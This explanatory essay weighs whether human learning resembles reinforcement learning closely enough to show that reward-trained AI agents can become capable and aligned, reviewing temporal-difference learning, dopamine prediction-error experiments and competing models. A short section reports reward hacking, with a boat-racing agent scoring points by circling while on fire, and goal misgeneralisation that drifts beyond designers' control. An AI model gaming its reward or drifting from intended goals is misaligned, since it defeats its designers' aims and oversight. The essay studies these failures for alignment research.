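# Does human learning resemble reinforcement learning closely enough to show that trial-and-error agents can become capable and aligned?

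## What is the argument from human learning to trial-and-error agents?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error, using the rewards that follow actions to learn which actions to take. In artificial intelligence, the term refers to a way of building agents, which are programs that start by acting more or less at random and improve as they receive rewards. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use it for a family of theories about how animals and people learn. Researchers in these fields have exchanged ideas for decades. Experiments on animals inspired many of the early algorithms, and neuroscientists later used those algorithms to interpret brain recordings.

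Because of that shared history, some AI researchers treat human learning as evidence about how machines might learn. People learn slowly and make many mistakes, yet most become able to run their own lives, and most come to care about others. If trial and error did that for people, perhaps it can do the same for an artificial agent. This matters in practice because AI developers already train their systems partly by reward. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Matt Riemer, a research engineer at IBM, told Brodsky that RL had become the most prominent way to train language models to reason through a problem.

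### The premises

Few people write the argument out in full. Its parts turn up in interviews and essays, and someone who defends one part may reject or ignore another. A fair reconstruction has three premises:

1. People learn largely by reinforcement.
2. By that route they become competent and mostly decent, even though the learning is slow and error-prone.
3. Artificial agents can share the features of human learning that are responsible for this.

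Conclusion: trial-and-error agents can become capable and aligned.

The conclusion joins two claims, and one can be true without the other. Competence and decency don't always occur together in people, since some fraudsters are skilled and many kind people are bad at their jobs. The capability version of the argument is about whether reward-trained agents can become good at things, and the alignment version is about whether they can come to want what people would wish them to want. Evidence for one version may not support the other. For example, proof that people learn to drive almost entirely by reward would strengthen the capability version but not the alignment version.

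The claim that trial-and-error agents can become aligned means that some reward function and some course of training would produce an aligned agent, whether or not anyone knows which. The claim that they will become aligned by default is much stronger, because it means that ordinary methods would usually produce one without any special invention. A single example is enough to support the first claim, but the second needs evidence about how wide a range of learners and upbringings leads to the same result. The eight billion people alive provide far fewer than eight billion independent cases for predicting how a differently built learner would turn out, because they share one basic brain design and nearly all of them grew up among other people.

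Richard Sutton, who invented several central RL methods, defends the capability version of the argument. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel, he described imitation as a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error and prediction learning. He did not claim there that such agents would be aligned. When Patel suggested giving AI systems prosocial values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disputes the premise that people learn largely by reinforcement, at least for intellectual work.

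On alignment, the researchers Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope point out that some learning process led people to care about others, and they think researchers can work out how and use the answer. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of RL agents, agrees that brains run RL algorithms but disputes what follows from that. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that a powerful RL agent would by default be callous if it lacked inborn social drives, the parts of the human reward function that make other people's feelings or approval rewarding in themselves. He calls the problem of aligning such agents unsolved, which leaves open whether they can be aligned.

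Byrnes was replying to a proposal by Sutton and David Silver, another leading RL researcher, for steering such agents. In the passage Byrnes quotes, Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could compute the agent's reward from measurements of the world, choosing and combining them to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction would then correct the reward over time. Silver and Sutton present this only as one approach that may work. Their proposal doesn't draw on the example of human upbringing, because it relies on someone repeatedly correcting the agent's reward function, and nobody does that for a child.

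### How a reinforcement learner works

An agent is anything that senses its situation, or state, and chooses actions that change it, such as a chess program, a rat in a maze or a person at work. Each action leads to a new state and some amount of reward, possibly none. The reward function is the rule that sets how much reward each state yields. A designer writes it for an artificial agent, and an animal is born with it. The theory allows any reward function. In his conversation with Patel, Sutton gave the examples of winning for a chess player and getting nuts for a squirrel.

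Reward carries little information because it is a single number, and an agent can't work out from a low reward alone what it should have done instead. In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, every training example comes with the correct answer. An RL agent has to find good actions by trying them, including some that look worse than the ones it already knows, or it would never discover that one of them is better. The agent therefore gives up some reward when it explores, and outside a simulation exploration can do much more serious harm. Andrew Barto, who developed much of the theory with Sutton, gave Brodsky the example of a robot that damages itself in a fall.

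Riemer added in the same article that an RL agent often seems to need far more exploration than a person would in the same situation. Researchers call this low sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needs a lot of experience to reach a given level of performance. People learn slowly too, but on Riemer's account RL agents are often slower still, so the human example does not by itself show that an agent learning at that pace will become competent.

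The agent learns a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. It also learns to estimate the value of a situation, which is the total future reward it expects from that point on. Value can differ sharply from reward. An hour in the dentist's chair yields very little reward but has a high value, because months without toothache follow it. A good policy favors actions that lead to situations with high value. The agent receives reward directly but has to estimate value from experience, so its estimates can be badly wrong in situations it hasn't experienced.

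Most RL methods also use value estimates for credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward. Suppose a chess player wins after forty moves. A crude method waits for the result and then strengthens all forty a little, including the blunders. Sutton described an alternative to Patel, in which the player learns to predict the chance of winning from any position. When a move captures a piece, the prediction rises, and that rise immediately strengthens the move. He applied the same account to someone building a company over ten years, for whom each sign that success has become more likely rewards the steps that led to it. If this is right, a learner can cope with a reward that comes once a decade, provided its predictions along the way are reasonably accurate.

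Agents also differ in how they use what they have learned. A model-free agent chooses actions based on stored values, while a model-based agent uses a learned model of the world to predict what each action would lead to. Suppose a bridge on the way to work closes. A purely model-free commuter has to drive up to the barrier, perhaps several times, before the stored value of that turn drops. A model-based commuter who hears about the closure on the radio plans another route before leaving the house.

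The premise that people learn largely by reinforcement is ambiguous, because a reinforcement learning agent can also learn a model of the world. Sutton told Patel that an agent has four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that constructs the agent's sense of where it is, and a model of what follows from what. He said explicitly that the agent learns this model from everything it senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part. So even in the kind of agent Sutton recommends, much of the knowledge comes from prediction and comparatively little from reward. The premise could mean that reward shapes most of what people know, which is a bold claim. It could also mean that people are agents with these four parts, which is much easier to believe and gives reward a smaller role.

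*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) reads the history more critically. It argues that RL inherited the central weakness of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only stimuli and responses and treated the mind as a black box. It also argues that an RL agent stores statistical regularities about reward and has no structured understanding of why an action works. This is a fair description of an agent that only stores values. It fits model-based agents much less well, since a model of what leads to what is the kind of internal structure that behaviourists left out. Part of the objection still applies to these agents, because the definition of RL doesn't guarantee a good model, and a person's competence may owe a lot to the quality of theirs.

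### The prediction error, worked through

The rise or fall in the chess player's expectations has an exact form. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is an RL method that updates value estimates at each moment by the change in expected future reward. The size of the update depends on the reward prediction error, the difference between what the learner received or now expects and what it expected a moment before:

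$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{state})$$

Here $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, $V$ is the learner's current estimate of value, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. If things turn out better than expected, $\delta$ (delta) is positive. If they turn out worse, it is negative. The learner then moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ (alpha, the learning rate) of the way towards the new one:

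$$V(\text{state}) \leftarrow V(\text{state}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The simplest case to calculate is Ivan Pavlov's famous experiment with dogs, in which food followed a cue. The dogs soon learned, without instruction, to salivate at the cue before any food appeared. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) treats this as a specific form of reinforcement learning. It is a simple form because the food comes whatever the dog does, so the dog only has to learn to predict it.

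Suppose the food is worth a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The cue starts with a value of 0, so the food is completely unexpected on the first trial. Nothing follows the food, so the value of the next state is 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The cue's value rises by a tenth of that, to 0.10. On the second trial the learner expects 0.10, so the error is 0.90 and the value rises by 0.09, to 0.19. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the cue's value and 1, so the value is $1 - 0.9^n$ after $n$ trials, or about 0.65 after ten.

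If no food comes on the eleventh trial, the reward is 0, nothing follows, and the learner expected 0.65. The learning rule gives a large negative error, 0 + 0 − 0.65 = −0.65, even though nothing has happened to the animal at that moment.

The appearance of the cue produces an error of its own. Suppose that the cue comes on at unpredictable times, so that the learner expects nothing just before it. When it appears, no reward has arrived yet, but the expected future reward jumps from 0 to the cue's value. That jump is a positive prediction error. With training, therefore, the error shrinks at the food and grows at the cue:

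| Trials completed | Value of the cue | Error when the cue appears | Error when the food arrives | Error if the food fails to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.96 |

A signal that tracked only reward would respond to the food as strongly on the thirtieth trial as on the first, and would not respond when the food failed to come. Experimenters can therefore test the TD rule's prediction, and neuroscientists have looked for the predicted pattern in the cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain.

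The learner uses the same prediction error to adjust its behaviour, or policy. An action becomes more likely in a given situation if a positive error follows it, and less likely if a negative error does.

### What "capable" and "aligned" have to mean

A learner can do well in a familiar situation by repeating whatever earned rewards there before. But people expect a capable person to have sound judgement too. Sound judgement here means choosing well in situations that past rewards did not cover, which includes knowing when not to act. A new nurse shows sound judgement when she sees an unfamiliar set of symptoms and calls a doctor, though she has never been rewarded for responding to those symptoms.

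Sound judgement depends on generalisation, the effect that learning in one situation has on behaviour in another. Sutton, who defends the capability version, conceded to Patel that the field has no methods that are good at this. He thinks current systems that generalise well do so because researchers adjusted them until they did. If people generalise well and the known learning rules do not explain why, then something else in people is responsible for their judgement, and the premise that artificial agents can share the responsible features has to cover it too.

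The argument tends to confuse two meanings of "aligned". In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. An agent could meet that description by reliably pursuing what its designers or users intend, or by caring about people's welfare. It could have either property without the other. A perfectly obedient agent would help a cruel user, and a caring one might refuse an order it thought harmful.

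The human example is mainly evidence about whether agents can learn to care about others. Most children come to care about other people, but few reliably pursue whatever their parents intend. So if the argument from human learning succeeds, it supports the hope that trial-and-error agents can learn to mean well, but it gives much less support to the hope that they will do as they are told.

Either kind of alignment can fail in two well-known ways. One is specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Byrnes cites an agent that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to follow the course, but it piled up points by driving in circles while on fire. The fault was in the reward function, which rewarded the wrong behavior.

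Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent behaves as intended in training but pursues a different goal in new situations. This can happen even with a faultless reward function. Training makes the agent's value estimates roughly match the reward it has received, but the two can differ in situations that training never included, and an agent that makes plans relies on its value estimates. Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug. Their inborn reward function would score the drug as very good, but they act on their learned values, which mark it as bad. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks or spoils the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

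Most of us admire the person who refuses the drug, which makes the example awkward for the alignment argument. The person sees nothing wrong with refusing, but a designer who wrote the reward function and wanted the agent to pursue what it rewards would see a loss of control. Some of what people count as decency may likewise consist of learned values that have drifted away from the rewards that formed them. Whether that is encouraging depends on where such values would drift in a nonhuman agent.

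### Three levels of resemblance

Human learning could resemble reinforcement learning (RL) at any of the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying information-processing systems. In this standard scheme from cognitive science, as described in the online encyclopedia OECS, the computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical hardware, such as neurons. *Reinforcement learning with Marr* (Niv and Langdon, 2016) notes that many people regard RL as the model case for this scheme, because the theory of maximising reward leads readily to algorithms, and these algorithms contain quantities that look strikingly like signals in the brain. The paper also reviews open questions at all three levels.

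At the computational level, people resemble RL agents because both face the problem of getting reward by acting. *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* mentions a rat in a maze, a bird deciding where to forage and a person trying to impress a new boss, all of whom start in an unfamiliar environment with no clear indication of how to reach their target. Brains must deal with such problems somehow, but the resemblance doesn't show how, because very different methods can solve the same RL problem. For example, a programmer can write a hundred random policies, keep the few that collect the most reward, vary those slightly and repeat. That procedure improves behaviour through reward, but no agent in it estimates a value or computes a prediction error.

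At the algorithmic level, the claim is that people solve the problem as many artificial agents do, by updating values through prediction errors. This could be false even though people respond to rewards. At the level of physical mechanism, the claim is that dopamine carries the prediction error in the brain. Artificial agents have no dopamine, but the dopamine evidence still bears on the algorithmic claim. If brain cells broadcast something like the $\delta$ in the equation above, that is a strong reason to think the brain runs something like the algorithm.

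How closely human learning must resemble reinforcement learning depends on what the argument claims. If the claim is only that some artificial agent can become capable, it is nearly enough that people and artificial agents face a similar learning problem. People show that a physical system can start with an infant's abilities and become competent in a complicated world. But this supports every approach to AI equally, including those that make little use of reward. Crediting trial and error in particular requires that people learn by a similar algorithm and that prediction errors drive much of human learning. The claim that reward-trained agents will become capable by default also requires that whatever else people bring to their learning, such as inborn knowledge or the help of a culture, is either dispensable or easy to supply.

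Even if human learning matched reinforcement learning at all three of Marr's levels, that would not be enough to show that trial-and-error agents can become aligned. Marr's levels describe how a learner learns, but what it comes to care about also depends on what it finds rewarding and on its experiences. Two agents with the same learning rule can end up wanting different things if one gets its reward from nuts and the other from checkmate. Barto told Brodsky that human reward functions come from mechanisms that evolved over millions of years, and that different parts of the brain probably receive different reward signals. He called alignment "a non-trivial problem" and said he had no prescription for it.

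The claim that reward-trained agents can be aligned therefore requires both that they learn the way people do and that their reward function does for them what the inborn one does for people. The claim that they will be aligned by default also requires that the reward functions designers would write anyway are good enough. How strong that assumption is depends on how much of human kindness is already in the reward function at birth. If crude rewards such as food, warmth and comfort, plus an ordinary childhood, are enough to make people care about others, then the learning algorithm is mostly responsible for their kindness, and designers might reproduce it without knowing much about human instincts. If caring depends on specific inborn social drives, an agent could have exactly the human learning algorithm and still not care about anyone.

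## Do dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors?

If the brain learns by something like temporal-difference (TD) learning, some signal in it should behave like the prediction error δ. Psychologists had reasons to expect an error signal decades before anyone could look for one. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed in rats that an animal does not always connect a cue with an outcome, such as food, that occurs close to it in time, as psychologists had at first assumed it would.

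Suppose a rat has learned to reliably expect food when a light comes on. The experimenter then plays a sound together with the light many times, and food follows as before. When the sound later comes on alone, the rat doesn't act as though it expects food. Psychologists call this blocking, because what the rat already knows about the light blocks it from learning about the sound. If the experimenter gives more food or a different kind when introducing the sound, the rat does learn about the sound. Learning seems to need an outcome that the animal did not fully expect.

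In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this idea into an equation. In a simplified form, each cue's predictive strength changes on each trial by

$$\Delta V_{\text{cue}} = \alpha\,(\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the reward that arrives, $\Sigma V$ is the sum of the predictions from all the cues present, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. Blocking follows because all the cues present share one error.

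Take a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.2. A rat that has finished its training with the light has a prediction of 1 for the light and 0 for the sound. When both come on, the total prediction is 1, the food is worth 1, and the error is 0, so the sound gains nothing however often the experimenter repeats the trial. A rat without the earlier training starts with 0 for both cues. Its error on the first trial is 1, so the light and the sound each gain 0.2, and they go on to share the prediction equally:

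| Trials with light and sound together | Strength of the sound, light already trained | Strength of the sound, no earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Many | 0 | 0.50 |

If the light's training had stopped at 0.9, the two cues would split the remaining 0.1 and the sound would end at 0.05. If the experimenter doubled the food when the sound first appeared, the error would return to 1 and the sound would gain 0.2 on that trial.

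The rule treats a trial as a single moment, so it can't predict when within the trial an animal will expect its food. It also can't explain latent inhibition, in which an animal that has often met a cue without consequences is slower to learn about it later. When a new cue comes on and no reward follows, the rule computes an error of 0 − 0, so the exposure should make no difference. TD learning solves the first problem by computing an error at every moment, so neuroscientists could compare these errors with the activity of brain cells second by second.

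### Recordings from monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, made the comparison with recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. In one task a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and received a drop of fruit juice for doing so. The neurons fire at a low background rate all the time, and the experimenters looked for departures from it. They found three patterns:

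- Before training, the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived.
- After several days of training, the burst came when the light appeared, and the juice itself no longer produced one.
- When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below the background rate at the moment when the juice would have come.

These are the positive error, the shift of the error to the cue, and the negative error that a TD learner would compute. The dip is the most impressive of the three because it came more than a second after the light, with nothing happening in between, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. In a related experiment, juice that came half a second early or late again produced a burst, even though the monkey fully expected it.

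Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons produced the bursts. The 1997 paper gives this range for responses to rewarding stimuli, before it describes the dip, while *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) applies it to the whole pattern. On either reading, a sizeable minority of the neurons behaved differently.

The bursts did not differ between a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, which is consistent with a signal that is a single number. A puff of air to the hand or salty water in the mouth did not produce these bursts, and very few of the neurons responded to cues that predicted something unpleasant. This evidence suggests that the signal covered rewards and missing rewards but not punishment, which some other system would have to handle.

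Schultz and colleagues also saw a limit in learning from only one number. An animal that can't tell which feature of a situation caused the error may learn the wrong lesson, such as approaching food when thirsty. They supposed that other brain structures supply the missing details.

### From correlation to cause

Dopamine activity could resemble a teaching signal without causing learning. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that the evidence stayed largely correlational for years because researchers couldn't switch dopamine neurons on and off precisely enough. Optogenetics gave them that control. Researchers make a chosen type of neuron produce a light-sensitive protein, and can then excite or silence only those cells by shining light through a fibre in the brain.

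Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, applied the method to Kamin's blocking experiment. Rats first learned that one cue predicted a reward. The researchers then added a second cue and activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the expected reward arrived. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the light pulse supplied an error where the reward alone would have produced none. The pulses did not change the rats' behavior at the time, but in a later test without stimulation the rats responded to the second cue, which blocking would normally have prevented them from learning. Activating the neurons between trials did not have this effect, so the timing of the dopamine mattered. Shining the light into rats whose neurons lacked the protein did not have it either, so the light itself did not explain the result.

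Briefly silencing dopamine neurons in rats at the moment of reward mimicked a negative prediction error. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* found that, in mice making visual choices, learning depended on the dopamine signal after the outcome and not on the signal before it, which tracked how much reward the mouse predicted. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that monkeys came to prefer an image followed by juice and optogenetic stimulation to one followed by juice alone. The preference took only 20 to 25 repetitions to develop.

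*Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* shows how dopamine might solve the credit assignment problem for actions. The researchers triggered a pulse of dopamine activity whenever a freely moving mouse performed a movement they had chosen. At first the mice made all similar movements more often, but with further pairings they narrowed their behaviour to the chosen one. The learned preference broke down when the researchers delivered the same number of pulses at random times. This is a pure form of trial and error, because the mice received only the dopamine pulse for moving, with no food or water.

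### How much of the evidence comes from people?

Very little of the human evidence comes from direct recording. Researchers can't put electrodes or light-sensitive proteins into healthy volunteers, so most human studies rely on brain scans or drugs. Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, used both. They gave some volunteers a drug that boosts dopamine and others a drug that blocks its receptors, then had them choose between symbols to win money. The people on the boosting drug were better at choosing the symbols that paid more. The drugs also changed the size of an error-like signal in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. But the scanner measured blood oxygen, which reflects many kinds of neural activity, so the study shows that dopamine affects the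 signal but not that dopamine neurons carry it.

Kishida, Saez and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine itself, in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals about actual and counterfactual reward*. Patients having brain surgery for Parkinson's disease played an investment game while a fine probe recorded dopamine release. The release tracked a mixture of two errors, one about what the patient had won or lost and one about what a different bet would have brought. The second error is not part of the simple TD rule, which uses only what actually happened. Parkinson's disease also kills dopamine neurons, so it is hard to infer from these patients how healthy brains work. The human results are compatible with the animal ones, but they would not be enough on their own to establish the theory.

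### Results that the classic account did not predict

Dudhabhate and Costa write that the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They add that simple temporal-difference (TD) models fit well mainly in tasks that a simple TD learner could solve. When experimenters gave animals other tasks, they found several results that the classic account had not predicted.

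Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Researchers first reported these ramps in 2013. A well-trained TD learner should have an error near zero all the way to the goal, because each step brings it as close to the reward as it expected. Some researchers concluded that ramps signal value or motivation rather than prediction errors.

Defenders of the prediction error can account for a ramp with a small change to the model. Suppose a reward of 1 lies three steps ahead and the discount factor is 0.9. The correct values are then about 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1, and each prediction error is zero. If the animal's sense of closeness to the reward exaggerates the last few steps, so that it uses the squares of those values (0.53, 0.66, 0.81 and 1), the errors become 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09, rising as the reward gets closer. This explanation works as long as further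 training doesn't correct the distortion.

Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that dopamine ramps depend on the time between trials, which any explanation now has to account for. Mice heard an eight-second tone and received sugar water a second after it ended. Ramps appeared only when the pitch of the tone changed as the reward drew nearer and the gap between trials was short, averaging 8 seconds instead of 55. They appeared or vanished on the first day after the researchers changed the gap. A version of the task in a virtual corridor also produced ramps only with short gaps. A distorted sense of closeness does not obviously depend on how long the animal waited before the trial began. It might be possible to add such a dependence to a TD model, but the simple version of the reply does not include it.

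Dopamine also seems to take part in learning when there is no reward to learn about, which is a deeper problem for the reward prediction error account. The standard test is sensory preconditioning. A rat first meets two neutral cues in sequence, say a tone and then a light. Later the light comes to predict food. If the rat then looks for food when it hears the tone, it must have learned the link between tone and light before either was associated with food. In *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) reported that brief bursts of dopamine activity were both sufficient and necessary for learning links of this kind. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured naturally occurring dopamine release in the same sort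 of task. Release in two parts of the rat striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later errors in predicting reward.

One possible reply is that new or surprising events are slightly rewarding in themselves. Schultz and colleagues' observation that dopamine neurons respond to novel stimuli for the first few presentations gives this some support. But if surprise worked as a reward, animals should come to value the cues that precede it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons during learning, with and without reward. The rats learned to associate the cues with whatever came next, whether that was a reward or a neutral cue, but the cues did not acquire value.

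This result changes how we should interpret the blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues. The dopamine pulse made the rats learn about the second cue, but it may have done so by teaching them that the cue leads to a particular reward, rather than by attaching value directly to the cue. For that reason, many researchers now prefer a more general proposal, in which dopamine signals errors in predicting many kinds of events, including rewards. Dudhabhate and Costa think that reconciliation with the classic account "seems impossible" in some cases, including learning without reward, although the general proposal keeps the idea of a prediction error.

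Dopamine neurons also differ from one another more than they would if they all broadcast a single prediction error. Some respond to movement or to the recent history of reward, and those that project to different regions have different activity patterns. The classic prediction-error pattern is clearest in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* (Lee, Sagiv and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these varied neurons could still be signaling prediction errors, each for a different feature of the situation. For example, a mouse running down a corridor might base its expectation of reward partly on its position, its speed and what it sees. In the model, each neuron computes an error for the part of the expectation that comes from one of these features. The neurons all respond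 to the reward itself, but their activity before it arrives is quite different because the features they follow change at different times.

This reasonably answers the worry that one number is too little to learn from, because it lets the brain correct the part of the prediction that was wrong. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A neuron that seems to track speed might be computing a speed-related prediction error, so experimenters have to work out in advance what pattern would be evidence against that interpretation.

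Some of the variety may reflect a second teaching signal that doesn't depend on reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) studied mice that learned to move left or right depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine followed an action prediction error, calculated without reward. This error is the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly it already tended to take that action in that situation. If a mouse rarely turns left at a sound, doing so produces a large error, which strengthens its tendency to turn left at that sound. The error shrinks as the mouse repeats the turn.

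A habit process strengthens whatever action was taken in a situation, whether or not it was rewarded, and it needs an action prediction error to do so. Such a process can't discover which action is good, because it would strengthen a bad habit as readily as a useful one. Greenstreet and colleagues found that the action prediction error works alongside the reward prediction error, which first steers the mouse towards the rewarded action before the habit process makes that action stable. Reward still drives learning in this account, but it isn't the only reason an action becomes more likely.

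### Learning backwards from rewards

All the accounts so far agree that the brain looks forward from a cue to what will follow it. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed the reverse in 2022, in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. Its model has the unwieldy name of adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR. The animal waits until something important happens and then looks back for what might have caused it. The steps are roughly these:

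1. The animal keeps a fading memory of recent events, such as a tone it heard a few seconds ago. The memory fades faster when events are frequent.
2. When a reward arrives, the animal checks whether the tone is still in that memory, and updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward.
3. It compares this estimate with how often the tone occurs in general. A tone that sounds all day long will precede most rewards by accident, so it is a poor candidate for a cause.
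4. To decide how to act when it next hears the tone, the animal converts the backward estimate into a forward prediction using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability.
5. Once the animal has identified the tone as a likely cause of reward, the tone becomes important too, and the animal starts to look for causes of the tone.

The conversion in step 4 is

$$P(\text{reward after cue}) = P(\text{cue before reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

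Suppose that the tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward. The animal's backward association, from reward to tone, is then 1. Rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so its forward prediction, from tone to reward, is only 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining and starts the search for its causes. It does not signal how far the reward departed from its expected value.

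Floeder and colleagues attribute the ramps to the memory window in step 1. When trials come quickly, the animal remembers only a short stretch of the past, so cues near the reward look like much better causes than cues at the start of the trial, and dopamine rises as the trial goes on.

The model also predicts, as TD models do not, that an animal should learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer. For Bayes' rule to work in a changing world, the animal has to estimate all the terms over the same stretch of the past. Suppose that stretch is an hour. If rewards come every minute, the animal updates its backward estimate sixty times, so each reward should count for about a sixtieth of the estimate. If they come every ten minutes, it updates only six times, and each reward should count for about a sixth. The animal should therefore learn ten times as much from each of the rarer rewards.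 In a TD model with a fixed learning rate, each trial closes the same fraction of the gap between predicted and actual reward, however long the animal waited for the trial.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, tested this on thirsty mice. A quarter-second tone preceded each drop of sugar water, and mice that had learned the connection licked before the drop arrived. One group had 50 trials a day, about a minute apart, and the other had 6, ten minutes apart. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn, and the second needed 8.8. Both took about the same total training time, roughly an hour and a half, so the extra trials did not measurably speed up learning.

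Dopamine followed the same rule. A response to the tone emerged after 36 trials in the group with frequent rewards and after 3.6 in the other. Two further groups, with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, also fit the rule, at 176 and 16.7 trials. Mice that learned to fear a tone before a shock likewise needed a third as many shocks when the shocks came a third as often. The rule failed only when trials were an hour apart. It predicted that the mice would learn in 1.3 trials, but they took 3.6, which is still very fast.

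Several dull explanations might have accounted for this, and Burke and colleagues checked the obvious ones:

| Possible explanation | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer trials a day leave the mice fresher or give them more nights to consolidate | Six trials a day, but only a minute apart | Slow learning, as with frequent rewards |
| Long waits teach the mice that the box itself predicts nothing | The same, plus about 55 minutes in the box afterwards | Slow learning |
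| Frequent tones are less noticeable | Ten-minute gaps with other tones sounding every minute | Fast learning, in about 9 trials |
| Any frequent reward slows learning | Ten-minute gaps with unannounced chocolate milk in between | Fast learning, in about 12 trials |

In another version, the tone still came every minute but sugar water followed only half the time, which doubled the gap between rewards. The mice learned after 45 rewards instead of about 90, so they learned twice as much from each reward, even though the tone was less reliable.

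Those mice also provided a direct test of the prediction error. In a TD model, a positive response to the cue and a dip at the missing reward both depend on the expectation of reward, so they should develop together. If value spreads backwards from the reward to the cue, the dip should come first. In the simulation that Schultz and colleagues published, the model learns the timing of the reward well before its response moves to the cue. In the mice, however, dopamine responses to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, and dips at the missing reward only after about 107. The mice did show the classic dip, but it seems to have appeared too late to have helped them learn what the tone meant.

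These results count heavily against standard TD models, but less heavily against modified ones. When Burke and colleagues gave a TD model a learning rate that grows with the gap between rewards, it came closer to the behaviour. They call the change ad hoc, since nothing else in the theory requires it, and the modified model still needed more total time to learn when trials were further apart. They also accept that a TD model might produce late dips if it learned the timing of reward only after learning the association.

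These numbers matter for the comparison with machines because researchers often measure sample efficiency by counting trials. On that measure, the same strain of mouse learning the same task looks ten times more efficient when it waits longer between trials. Burke and colleagues suspect that skills still need repetition for other reasons, such as learning to make fine sensory or motor distinctions.

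### The dispute over free rewards

The strongest evidence against ANCCR comes from an experiment by Qian and colleagues on contingency degradation. An animal learns that a cue leads to reward, and the experimenter then adds rewards between trials. The cue still leads to reward as often as before, but it is less informative because reward now also comes without it. Animals usually respond to the cue less as a result. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* describes informativeness as a comparison of rates: a cue matters to the extent that reward comes faster during the cue than in the setting as a whole.

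Qian and colleagues compared extra rewards that came without warning with extra rewards that followed a different cue. The unannounced rewards weakened the original cue more. ANCCR in its basic form should predict equal weakening, because in both cases a reward arrives without the original cue before it. TD learning can explain the difference. An unannounced reward can come at any moment between trials, which raises the value of waiting, so the original cue marks a smaller improvement when it appears. Announced rewards raise the value of waiting less, because none can arrive until the other cue has come on.

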